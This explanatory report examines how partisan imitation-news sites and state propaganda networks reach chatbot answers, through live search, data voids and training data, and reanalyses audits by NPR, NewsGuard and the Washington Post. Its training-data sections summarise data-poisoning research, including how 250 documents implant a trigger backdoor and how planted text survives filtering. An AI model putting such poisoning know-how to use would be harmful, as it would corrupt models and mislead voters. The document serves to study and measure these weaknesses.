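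Local elections have many data voids because few people report on them. The United States has lost almost two-thirds of its newspaper journalists since 2005, according to AFP's *Phony 'news' portals surpass US newspaper sites, researchers say* (2024). A presidential candidate's housing policy gets thousands of articles, while a city council candidate's may get one line in a report on a candidates' forum. Voters also ask about a single candidate, office and issue, and the chatbot can make the search even more specific when it rewrites the question. An independent page that answers the question may not exist.

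NPR's test included five Michigan city council candidates whom the Wolverine State Report, one of the 37 sites, had covered. Bot Mutiny reports that ChatGPT cited the site for all five, though NPR asked each question only once.

The Marsh example shows how a void can make a reputation score ineffective. If the Courier had closed before the campaign, the Ledger would have moved up to fourth place, still outside the top three. If the voter guide hadn't covered Millbrook either, the remaining scores would have been 12 for the campaign, 11 for the council minutes and 10 for the Ledger. The chatbot would then have read the Ledger despite its reputation score of zero, because a ranking only compares the pages that are available.

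Google says it has made changes to limit AI Overviews on searches with little high-quality information. Showing no summary is sensible in those cases, because a ranking formula can't find a good page if none exists. But such searches can be hard to recognise. A search for an invented name may return almost nothing, while a search for Sean McCann could return 16 tidy articles from the Kalamazoo Beacon and appear to be well covered. Google also acknowledges that answers in AI Mode, its more conversational search, may reflect an imbalance if most of the information on the web takes one view. An operator can easily create that imbalance when a candidate has had little other coverage.

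### Newspapers that block AI crawlers

A newspaper can cover a race and still be missing from a chatbot's search because it blocks AI crawlers. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (December 2025, revised April 2026), Zhao and Berman report that about 75 per cent of the 30 large newspaper publishers in their main sample blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, starting in mid-2023. The share was below 60 per cent among the 500 largest news sites and below 10 per cent among top retailers.

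Large publishers seem to have lost some readers by blocking crawlers. Zhao and Berman compared publishers that blocked crawlers with those that had not, and estimated that blocking reduced weekly visits by about 7 per cent within six weeks. Three sources of traffic data gave similar estimates, but only one was statistically significant. The effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and publishers ranked 101st to 500th showed no fall.

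Zhao and Berman think the most likely explanation is that chatbots mentioned the blocked newspapers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. If so, other sources may have replaced those newspapers in the answers. But Zhao and Berman measured visits to newspapers, not what chatbots cited, and their main analysis stops before May 2024.

Misinformation sites are much less likely than reputable news sites to bar AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among those with a robots.txt file, 60.0 per cent of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing this rose from 23 per cent in September 2023 to nearly 60 per cent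 in May 2025.

Reputable and misinformation sites differ less in how often they refuse a crawler's requests outright than in how often they ask it to stay away. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 24.8 per cent of reputable sites and 25.6 per cent of misinformation sites refused requests from Anthropic's ClaudeBot. For another Anthropic crawler, the figures were 18.0 and 10.2 per cent.

Nobody has shown that blocking raises the share of weak sources in chatbots' answers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues make no claim about how models behave, so the link is an inference, though a plausible one in a district with only one real newspaper. In the Marsh example, blocking by the Courier would change the ranking just as much as the newspaper's closure would.

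A newspaper that blocks one crawler can still be open to others. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training data and OAI-SearchBot for search, so a newspaper that blocks only GPTBot may still appear in ChatGPT's results. Some publishers also supply content to OpenAI directly. To measure the effect of blocking search crawlers, researchers would have to ask chatbots the same local questions before and after newspapers do so, and compare the citations.

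### Why Google and ChatGPT give different results

ChatGPT repeatedly cited the 37 sites in NPR's test, while Gemini and Google's AI Overviews did not. Google spokesperson Davis Thompson told NPR that the company's AI features are "built on Search ranking systems" designed to show high-quality content and block spam. Google has spent more than 20 years developing those systems, and in 2025 it described further measures to keep spam out of AI Overviews. In the Marsh example, this would be like giving reputation a high weight and removing some pages before ranking the rest.

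NPR's results fit that explanation but don't prove it. In early October, VisionHeight found at least one of the sites on Google's first page of results, above Ballotpedia. Thompson said Google had detected a policy violation in that case and taken "swift action". If Google acted before NPR ran its tests on 22 and 23 October, that action may have contributed to the clean results, along with the ranking. Google's AI Overview also repeated the false claim about James Talarico at a time when there were few reliable pages about it.

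OpenAI reveals less about its ranking. It mentions "multiple factors" intended to find relevant, reliable information but doesn't list them. Its spokesperson Nate Evans told NPR that ChatGPT cites a range of sources so that people can "make their own judgements". A system that ranks new sites higher will pick up more imitation newspapers, but also more honest small sites. A local news site that three laid-off reporters started last month would have the same reputation score as the Ledger.

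Google may also have more real newspapers to choose from. DemandSphere, a search-optimisation vendor, says a site can block Google-Extended, the robots.txt label that covers use of its pages for Gemini, and still appear in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Those features rely on Googlebot, the crawler behind Google's ordinary results, which few newspapers can do without. So a newspaper that blocks every crawler with an AI label could disappear from ChatGPT's search but remain in Google's. No published test shows how much of the difference in NPR's results this explains.

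Even two products that use the same model and search engine can give different results. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search*, a guide for software developers, includes sample code for connecting Gemini to Google Search, with an optional list of websites to exclude. A company building a voter-information chatbot could put all 37 sites on that list, but it would first need to know about them.

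## How mass-published pages enter training data

Web pages reach a chatbot's answers much more slowly through training than through live search. A crawler must copy the page, software must extract its text, the text must pass several filters, and a company must train and release a model. Most web pages don't make it through all of these steps.

### From web page to model

Many developers start with Common Crawl's public archive, which adds a new crawl of roughly two billion pages each month, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council. DFRLab searched the archive for pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. The network had been building its English-language site since 2023, but in November 2024 the archive held 37 of its pages. A year later it held about 40,000. DFRLab thinks the site had probably become more valuable to Common Crawl's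 crawler. The archive could take similarly long to collect many pages from a month-old American site with few links to it.

A crawler can also copy a page and miss its text. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running its scripts, so if a script loads the article, the archived copy doesn't contain it. DFRLab found such copies of pages from the websites of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media. Press releases on the same sites did not depend on scripts, so the archive captured their text.

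In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the text an attacker plants in comments on other people's websites survives the steps after crawling. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4 per cent had comment sections. The researchers replaced the comments in their own copies of these pages with planted text and ran the copies through the filters for Dolma 3, an open training set.

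| Step | Share that survives |
|---|---|
| Extracting the text from the page's code | 71.9% |
| Rules on length, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| English-language filter | 40.4% |
| Quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplying these rates by the share of pages with comment sections gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training set:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.288 \times 0.404 \times 0.471 \approx 0.0013$$

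That is about one page in 750. People who own a website have better odds because they don't need a comment section, and their pages should pass the language filter if they write in English. Only the rules and the quality filter would then remove many pages, leaving about 14 per cent. If a crawler copied all 460 pages that VisionHeight linked to the network promoting Democrats, roughly 60 would remain after filtering. This estimate is very rough because campaign pages differ from pages with comments, and other developers use other filters.

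The quality filter is a small program that scores how closely a text resembles material the filter's makers consider good, such as encyclopaedia articles or educational writing. It doesn't check whether the text is true. Fluent AI-written prose about a candidate's housing plan could score well. In Graf and colleagues' test, planted text survived the filters about as often as real comments did.

### What happens to near-identical pages

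Removing duplicates made no difference to the planted comments, which sat on otherwise dissimilar pages. It matters much more for a network of similar sites. One common method breaks each page into short, overlapping runs of words and drops a page that shares too many with another.

If the sentence "Ellen Marsh is the stronger choice for Millbrook voters who care about housing costs" is copied with "school funding" in place of "housing costs", the two versions share eight of their 12 different five-word runs, or 67 per cent. If the copy keeps "housing costs" but changes the candidate to David Cole and the town to Ashford, they share only three of 17, or 18 per cent. A filter is therefore more likely to drop a second page about Marsh than a page about Cole from the same template. It reduces exact clones to a single copy, but may keep almost all the pages from a template that covers many candidates.

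Even exact copies of a page can stay in a training set if the crawler collected them in different months. FineWeb, another open training set built from Common Crawl, removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million articles from state media in it. Removing duplicates across the whole set would have left 58 million. If an operator leaves a site online after the election, later crawls can add more copies of the same pages to such a set.

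Developers then decide how much weight to give each source. They can show a model an encyclopaedia several times and sample only part of the general web, or exclude some material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes extra filtering of Russian-language text because so much of it reflects state propaganda or laws that suppress other views. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that about two-thirds of planted claims kept their meaning after being rewritten this way, so rewriting offers only partial protection.

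The archive's contents also depend on which publishers have opted out of crawls. Li and colleagues report that among English-language state media pages in FineWeb, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. They attribute the last jump, from late 2024, to independent public broadcasters opting out. They applied 2025 ratings of government control to every year, but the rise is similar with 2022 ratings, from 33 to 82 per cent. State media of all kinds made up only 0.19 per cent of English pages in 2025. The share was much larger in smaller languages, at 7.8 per cent for Belarusian and 17.8 per cent for Uyghur.

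### Dating the two routes

ChatGPT cited some of the 37 sites when NPR tested it on 22 and 23 October 2026, just over five weeks after their operator had registered them. It displayed links to the sites, which suggests it found them through live search. The dates alone don't rule out training, because a company could complete a small training update in five weeks.

It is harder to tell whether a chatbot got an older site's content from training or from a search. Clock Tower X's pages for Israel, some of them online since 2025, are already in Common Crawl, so a model released in 2026 could have been trained on them and also retrieved them in a search.

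By the time pages from autumn 2026 reach newly trained models, few people will care who was the stronger choice that year. But the pages could still affect a model's answers about the same politicians if they run again in 2028.

### What 250 documents can do

Data poisoning means planting text in training data to change how a model behaves. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described two practical ways to do it. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys a lapsed address on the list can decide what later users of the dataset download from it. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia, which many developers use for training. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could reach up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). That would be about 0.27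 per cent of Dolma, a typical training set.

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, as researchers had generally assumed. Such a requirement would make large models very hard to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models got more text, as is usual. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random words and word fragments. The documents were meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

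One hundred poisoned documents were too few to implant a trigger, but 250 were enough in models of every size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The success of a second trigger, which made a model switch from English to German, also depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage.

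The experiment shows that 250 malicious documents can make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a narrower result than DFRLab's reading that they can compromise the answers of very large and capable models. Nothing else in the training data contains the trigger phrase, so no other text teaches the model a different way to continue, whereas a claim about a politician has to compete with every other page about that politician. The gibberish also appears only when someone types the trigger, while a planted political claim would have to show up in answers to ordinary questions.

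The models in the experiment also lacked the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish would persist after it. They left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents.

An obscure candidate may be an easier target than a famous one, because there is less text to compete with. *Layer of Truth* (2025) found a different pattern in models that received extra training on false statements, such as that ice hockey uses a ball and not a puck. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised or time-specific ones, and the models' answers tended to flip suddenly, not gradually. These results may not apply to a candidate for state auditor, though, because the experiment overwrote facts the models had already learned, and a model may have learned nothing about such a candidate.

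### Planting a preference

The closest experiment to the 37 sites is by Graf and colleagues, who tried to make models prefer one company to its rival. Their planted text favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. The reasons varied, including comfort, cost and safety, much as the network's "stronger choice" statements cover housing, taxes and other issues in turn. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

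A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained without planted text, favoured the chosen company 52.5 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. When planted text made up 0.001 per cent of the training data, the figure rose to 63.7 per cent. By a rough calculation, that share is about 520,000 words and word fragments, not far above the 420,000 in the 250 gibberish documents. A hundred times as much planted text raised the figure only to 71.5 per cent.

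Training the models to act as chatbots removed most of this effect. The same model then favoured the chosen company 53.6 per cent of the time at the lowest dose, compared with 51.3 per cent for a clean model. Larger models kept a smaller share of the effect than smaller ones. Planted text written as plain prose, without labels marking the question and the answer, left no effect in the largest model.

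This is fairly reassuring about the 37 sites, but the models were tiny by commercial standards, and their chatbot training was much simpler than what large companies do. The dose was also high for a small network. Graf and colleagues used 40 short passages for each pair of companies, so even the lowest dose probably repeated each passage hundreds of times.

The best evidence that training text can change political answers concerns Chinese state media. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) found that 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training set, matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. The researchers then trained Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, further on such material. After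 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80 per cent of the time when asked in Chinese.

Those documents were concentrated at the end of training, so they probably had more influence than the same number scattered through trillions of words. Waight and colleagues also looked for signs of the effect in commercial models. In a blind comparison, people rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to the government than the English one 75 per cent of the time. That fits their explanation, but answers in two languages can differ for many reasons, including the typical views of people who write in each language.

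A smaller study, *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026), gives reason for caution about predicting a model's politics from its training. It compared how four open models, which developers had adapted from the same base for different language communities, responded to questions about ten Russian narratives on the war in Ukraine. The model adapted for Ukrainians resisted the narratives least when the questions were in Russian, and the one adapted for Russians rejected them most firmly.

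A government that controls a country's press can supply a large share of the text about itself in a model's training data, but a network of 37 websites doesn't have that much control over English-language text about American politics.

### The Pravda network

Russia's Pravda network is the best-known attempt to influence chatbots by publishing in bulk. It had about 150 sites in early 2025, including about 40 in Russian that used the names of Ukrainian regions, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It copies and translates content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the French agency Viginum traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

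NewsGuard counted 3.6 million articles from the Pravda network in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. ISD put the 2024 figure at about 6,000 a day, rising to as many as 23,000 in May 2025, according to the website PULSE-Z. Few people visit the sites. John Mark Dougan, the reported leader of CopyCop, told a Moscow conference in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that propagandists have thought of influencing AI this way, but not that the Pravda network's operators share his aim.

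The network's material can also reach training data through other websites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that used Pravda pages as sources. If an editor adds a Pravda claim to an article, the claim can enter training data as part of Wikipedia's text, and a filter that blocks Pravda's own addresses won't remove it.

### One-third or one-twentieth

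In March 2025 NewsGuard published the audit that made the network famous. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time when NewsGuard's analysts asked about 15 of its false stories. The chatbots debunked the claim in 48 per cent of answers and gave no clear response in 18 per cent, according to The Decoder. These percentages are consistent with 450 answers, or three questions to each chatbot about each story.

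Seven months later, a study in Harvard's HKS Misinformation Review reached a very different result. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions on 22 April 2025. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for 416 answers in total. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site.

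The choice of questions explains part of the gap. NewsGuard asked only about false stories that the network had spread. Alyukov and colleagues took five questions from NewsGuard, wrote five about equally obscure Pravda stories, and added three about well-known claims that the press had widely debunked. Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, includes a NewsGuard question about whether President Zelensky had banned Truth Social. But the questions about well-known claims produced less than a quarter of the answers, so they can't have brought the rate down from 33 to 5 per cent by themselves.

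The choice of chatbots may explain more of the difference between the tests. NewsGuard included smaller products, such as You.com and Inflection's Pi, and did not publish separate results for each chatbot. The six weeks between the tests could also matter, because companies had time to react to NewsGuard's publicity. Sadeghi reports that when NewsGuard tested again in May, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian claims, now with links to other propaganda outlets.

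Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard's scoring, saying it mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's published categories separate the two, but outsiders can't check how its analysts applied them because NewsGuard did not release its full list of questions or its coding rules. NewsGuard also sells data that AI companies can use to block false claims, so it has an interest in showing that they need such data.

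### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain the Pravda citations better than LLM grooming does. All 34 citations appeared in answers to the narrow questions, which had little reliable coverage, and none appeared in the 96 answers about well-known claims. They reason that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its sites should have been cited in answers to all kinds of questions.

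This is good evidence about search but weak evidence about training. The links show only what the chatbots retrieved, and 17 of the 21 false answers had no Pravda link. About two-thirds of the false answers came from Gemini, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. The 17 answers without a link might come from training data, other websites or invention. Alyukov and colleagues think invention is unlikely because several chatbots made the same mistakes, but they acknowledge that they did not test every alternative.

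The two explanations also overlap. In its own summary, NewsGuard accuses the network of infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", which refers to search, not training. An operator can create or fill a data void on purpose, as Russian media did with the invented Danish pilot. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda copies everything, whether or not Western media have covered it, so it doesn't seem to be targeting voids. They may be right about its intentions, but a network that copies everything will fill many voids by accident.

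Later tests give widely different figures, mostly because they use different kinds of questions. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested only claims that Kremlin-aligned sites were promoting and mainstream outlets had not covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the claim in about 70 per cent of answers, though many of those answers named the source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20 per cent of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34 per cent. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral gave answers ranging from an unqualified yes to saying there was no evidence.

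In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe a much larger test. Their system generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10 per cent of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives even when the questions came from propaganda, and the rate was lower for questions from ordinary news.

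In a July 2026 study of 3,000 chatbot answers, the think tank Demos looked at claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and the EU has sanctioned. Five models supported or amplified its claims about one time in six, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

The result from Latvia fits worst with both explanations. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 chatbot answers about the country's 2026 parliamentary election. In Russian, 34.6 per cent of answers cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states, compared with 4.0 per cent in Latvian. But the Pravda network supplied only 1 per cent of those citations. Most went to open Russian state media and institutions, and they appeared most often on well-documented topics, so a data void can't explain them. The answers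 were generally factual but rarely disclosed that a source was state-owned.

| Test | What the questions were about | Answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false Pravda stories | probably 450 | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 10 obscure claims, 3 well-known ones | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from a sanctioned Russian group | 3,000 | about 17% supported or amplified the claim |
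| GDI, October 2026 | Claims without mainstream coverage | 256 | about 70% repeated the claim, many with a caveat |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | The Latvian election | 18,263 | Pravda was 1% of hostile-state citations |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Kremlin claims and Ukraine news | nearly 90,000 | under 10% agreed with the Kremlin |

These results can all be right, because a chatbot may do badly on an obscure false claim and well on the questions people usually ask about Ukraine. Claims about American local races have more in common with GDI's obscure claims than with general questions about the war.

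### Looking inside a model

None of these tests isolates what a model learned in training. DFRLab tried to isolate it using Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chatbot training or web search. The researchers entered the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model could continue it. A model that reproduces the rest word for word was almost certainly trained on the text, probably many times.

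The model almost exactly completed a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model could not complete anything from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Doppelganger operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have seen each article too rarely to memorise it.

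A model that can recite an article won't necessarily treat its claims as true, and a model can also pick up a slant from text it can't recite. The method can still distinguish text learned in training from text found through search. DFRLab couldn't use it to settle the argument over Pravda, because Meta stopped collecting text for this model in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

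## How often chatbots cited partisan sites in tests

Three American tests in autumn 2026 measured how often chatbots cited partisan sites through live search by counting the links in their answers. NPR found links to the network of 37 sites in about half of ChatGPT's answers, and NewsGuard found links to imitation local news sites in about half of the answers from seven chatbots. The Washington Post, which looked at voter guides, found links to the Ballot Brief in 75 per cent of Copilot's answers, but in only 4 per cent of ChatGPT's by the second round of testing. The testers chose the questions in all three tests, and nobody has measured how often chatbots cite such sites when voters ask their own questions.

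### NPR's test of the 37 sites

NPR wrote 37 questions and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search each one once on 22 and 23 October. One question was which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District care about affordability. Bot Mutiny reports that ChatGPT listed Sean McCann first, credited him with the "Most detailed published affordability plan" and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, which covers only McCann.

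By NPR's count, 19 of ChatGPT's 37 answers cited at least one article from the network. Seventeen of those cited an imitation local news outlet, and two cited the network's state-level sites. Gemini cited none of the sites, though it declined to answer seven questions. The sites didn't appear on Google's first page of results or in its AI Overviews either.

These figures are hard to reconcile with ChatGPT citing the Wolverine State Report every time for five Michigan council candidates. That appears to be a state-level site, and only two of the 19 answers cited one. NPR may have asked about the council candidates outside this set of 19, or covered several of them in one question.

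Nineteen out of 37 is 51 per cent, but another 37 questions of the same kind would probably have given a somewhat different number. The usual rough formula for a 95 per cent interval gives

$$0.514 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.514 \times 0.486}{37}} \approx 0.514 \pm 0.161$$

or about 35 to 67 per cent. The result is therefore consistent with ChatGPT citing the network on a third of such questions, or on two-thirds.

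This interval accounts only for random variation among similar questions, and it assumes that the 37 answers were independent, which they probably weren't. If ChatGPT's search finds the Beacon for a question about McCann and affordability, it is more likely to find it for one about McCann and taxes. In the extreme case, if the questions covered ten races and all answers about the same race had the same result, NPR would effectively have had ten observations, and the interval would run from about 20 to 82 per cent. The interval also doesn't account for NPR's choice of subjects, changes in ChatGPT's search after those two days, or different results for users elsewhere.

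Asking each question only once affects the overall figure less than it affects the results for individual questions. Asking 37 questions once usually gives a better estimate of an average than asking seven questions five times, but a single run may not distinguish a site that appears every time from one that appears half the time. When NPR later ran one query five times, ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time but gave McCann the most detailed plan in only some of the answers.

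Gemini cited no partisan sites in 30 answers, but a true citation rate of up to about 10 per cent is still plausible.

### NewsGuard's audit

NewsGuard's analysts published their audit in Politico Magazine on 25 September. They picked six left-leaning and six right-leaning pink slime sites and collected 168 answers from seven chatbots, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). The questions concerned candidates and issues that the sites had already covered. The analysts state this condition in the opening of their article, which SEJ's *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026) reproduces, but it can easily be left out when someone shortens the result to "nearly half".

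The published percentages fit 24 answers from each chatbot, which would allow two for each of the 12 sites. Converted back into counts, they are:

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site, out of 24 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 | 29.2% |
| All seven | 81 of 168 | 48.2% |

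One answer changes a chatbot's result by about four percentage points, so the order in the middle of the table means very little. Claude and Copilot differ by one answer. The ten-answer gap between ChatGPT and Grok is harder to attribute to chance.

Gemini cited partisan sites in ten of its 24 answers, so the absence of such citations in NPR's test is weak evidence that Gemini is immune. The two tests covered different sites. The sites in NPR's test were about five weeks old, and Google had already acted against at least one of them, so Google's systems may be better at keeping out brand-new sites than older partisan ones.

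Left-leaning sites appeared in 61 answers (36.3 per cent) and right-leaning ones in 20 (11.9 per cent). These add up to 81, the total number of answers that cited any of the sites, so it seems that no answer cited sites from both sides. If half the questions dealt with each side's sites, chatbots cited left-leaning sites in about 73 per cent of answers to the questions about them, and right-leaning sites in about 24 per cent. The overall figure of 48 per cent would then be an average of these two very different rates.

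NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks published much more often during the period. That could reasonably explain the gap in citations, since a site with more pages can match more questions. But six sites on each side is a small sample, and one busy network could account for most of the gap. The result isn't evidence that chatbots prefer Democrats, because a different dozen sites, or a month in which conservative networks published more, could have reversed it.

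The audit's most useful finding is that only one of the 168 answers identified a cited site as partisan. The other 80 answers that cited such a site gave the user no warning. In 13 answers (7.7 per cent), a partisan site was the only source named in the text, although other links sometimes followed. The choice of questions affects how many answers cite a partisan site, but there is no obvious reason why it would make chatbots so consistently omit who runs one. When Drop Site asked about Paxpoint by name, three of five chatbots mentioned the site's sponsor. They can evidently find such information when asked about a site, but they rarely include it when asked about a candidate.

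Novaknown uses Alaska's Senate race to illustrate the problem. The Alaska Independent, whose owner registered its web address on 30 May, belongs to American Independent Media, the nonprofit that NewsGuard tied to five Democratic sites in 2022. The Alaska Navigator belongs to One Nation, which is aligned with Republicans. The Juneau Independent, a local news outlet, revealed who owned both sites in August and had to explain that it had no connection with the Alaska Independent. A voter who saw the three names under a chatbot's answer could not have told from them which was the real news outlet.

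NewsGuard sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it benefits if people worry about chatbots' sources. Choosing the sites and questions leaves more room for bias than counting links, which leaves little. Nobody outside the company has repeated the audit.

### The Washington Post's voter guides

Working with the data firm Promptwatch, The Post asked chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Perplexity to make a voter guide for an address in each of the country's 3,100 counties. It asked them to list every race in November 2026 and what the candidates said about the biggest issues.

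Duncan and Schaul report that ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22 per cent of its answers, making it ChatGPT's top source in September, and that Copilot cited it in 75 per cent. It is unclear how many answers each percentage covers. If all six chatbots had been tested on all 3,100 addresses, there would be about 18,600 guides, but they describe an analysis of "more than 3,000". If the Post divided the addresses among the chatbots, each figure covers about 500 answers. Even then, the sampling error on ChatGPT's 22 per cent would be about four points either way, much less than in the other two tests.

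The bigger uncertainty is why ChatGPT's figure fell to 4 per cent in a second round, after the Post showed OpenAI its results. It looks like OpenAI made a correction, but Ballotpedia, the long-established voter guide, also stopped blocking ChatGPT that week. Two researchers who had led analytics for Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign had discovered that faulty security settings were causing the block. With Ballotpedia available again, ChatGPT might have relied less on the Ballot Brief even if OpenAI had done nothing.

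Unlike ChatGPT, Claude linked to the Ballot Brief often only in the second round, though the Post gives no percentage. Someone who ran the test only in September would have concluded that ChatGPT was prone to citing the site and Claude wasn't, roughly the opposite of what they would have concluded in October.

The Post, unlike NPR and NewsGuard, also checked whether the answers were accurate. The chatbots failed to name the voter's congressional district 48 per cent of the time, and 22 per cent of the districts they did name were wrong, so about one guide in nine sent the voter to the wrong House race. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were each wrong for more than a fifth of addresses. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode were wrong least often, but only because they usually left the district out. Gemini's seven refusals in NPR's test pose the same problem, because refusing to answer avoids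 citing a bad source but doesn't help the voter.

Some errors are hard to explain by a partisan motive. Claude told a voter in Wyoming that Curt Meier and Ana Cordova were competing for a Senate seat, when Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri. Schaul and Duncan write that incorrect information often came from websites that also seemed to be AI-made, but they give no figure.

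### Comparing the three

| | NPR | NewsGuard | Washington Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 22–23 October | Published 25 September | September, then a second round in October |
| Systems | ChatGPT, Gemini, Google search | Seven chatbots | Chatbots from six companies |
| Questions | 37, on races the network covered | On candidates and issues that 12 partisan sites had covered | One request for a voter guide, with an address in every county |
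| Size | One run per question | 168 answers, apparently 24 per chatbot | More than 3,000 guides |
| What counted | A link to the 37-site network | A link to a partisan site posing as local news | A link to the Ballot Brief |
| Main result | ChatGPT 19 of 37 (51%), Gemini none | 81 of 168 (48.2%), with one disclosure | ChatGPT 22%, then 4%; Copilot 75%; Claude often, but only in the second round |

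The largest percentage in the table, Copilot's 75 per cent, refers to a voter guide that nobody has shown to be partisan. The Post's figures show how easily a new, AI-built site can become a major source, but they can't be added to a count of partisan citations.

The similar results from NPR and NewsGuard don't confirm each other either, because both organisations asked about subjects that they knew the sites had covered, which pushes the rate up. Suppose that chatbots cite a partisan site for half of the questions on such subjects and for no other election questions. If 2 per cent of election questions concern such subjects, the rate for all election questions is 1 per cent. If 20 per cent do, it is 10 per cent. NPR's and NewsGuard's results are compatible with both rates.

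Testing whether chatbots reveal a site's backers requires many answers that cite the site, and a random sample of questions might produce hardly any. Choosing questions this way therefore works well for finding a weakness, but it can't measure how often voters encounter it.

The Post's question suited the Ballot Brief, although the Post didn't write it with any particular site in mind. The Post asked for every race at one address, and the Ballot Brief is a candidate database that lets users enter an address. Few voters are likely to type such a thorough request, and a question like "is McCann any good on housing" would lead the chatbot to look for different pages. Voters' questions are also often less clean and complete than the ones testers tend to write, and even small changes in wording can matter. The Social Science Research Council's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* summarises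 an audit of six commercial chatbots, which found that their answers about emerging news were acutely fragile when the prompts were imperfect.

### Citations and false claims

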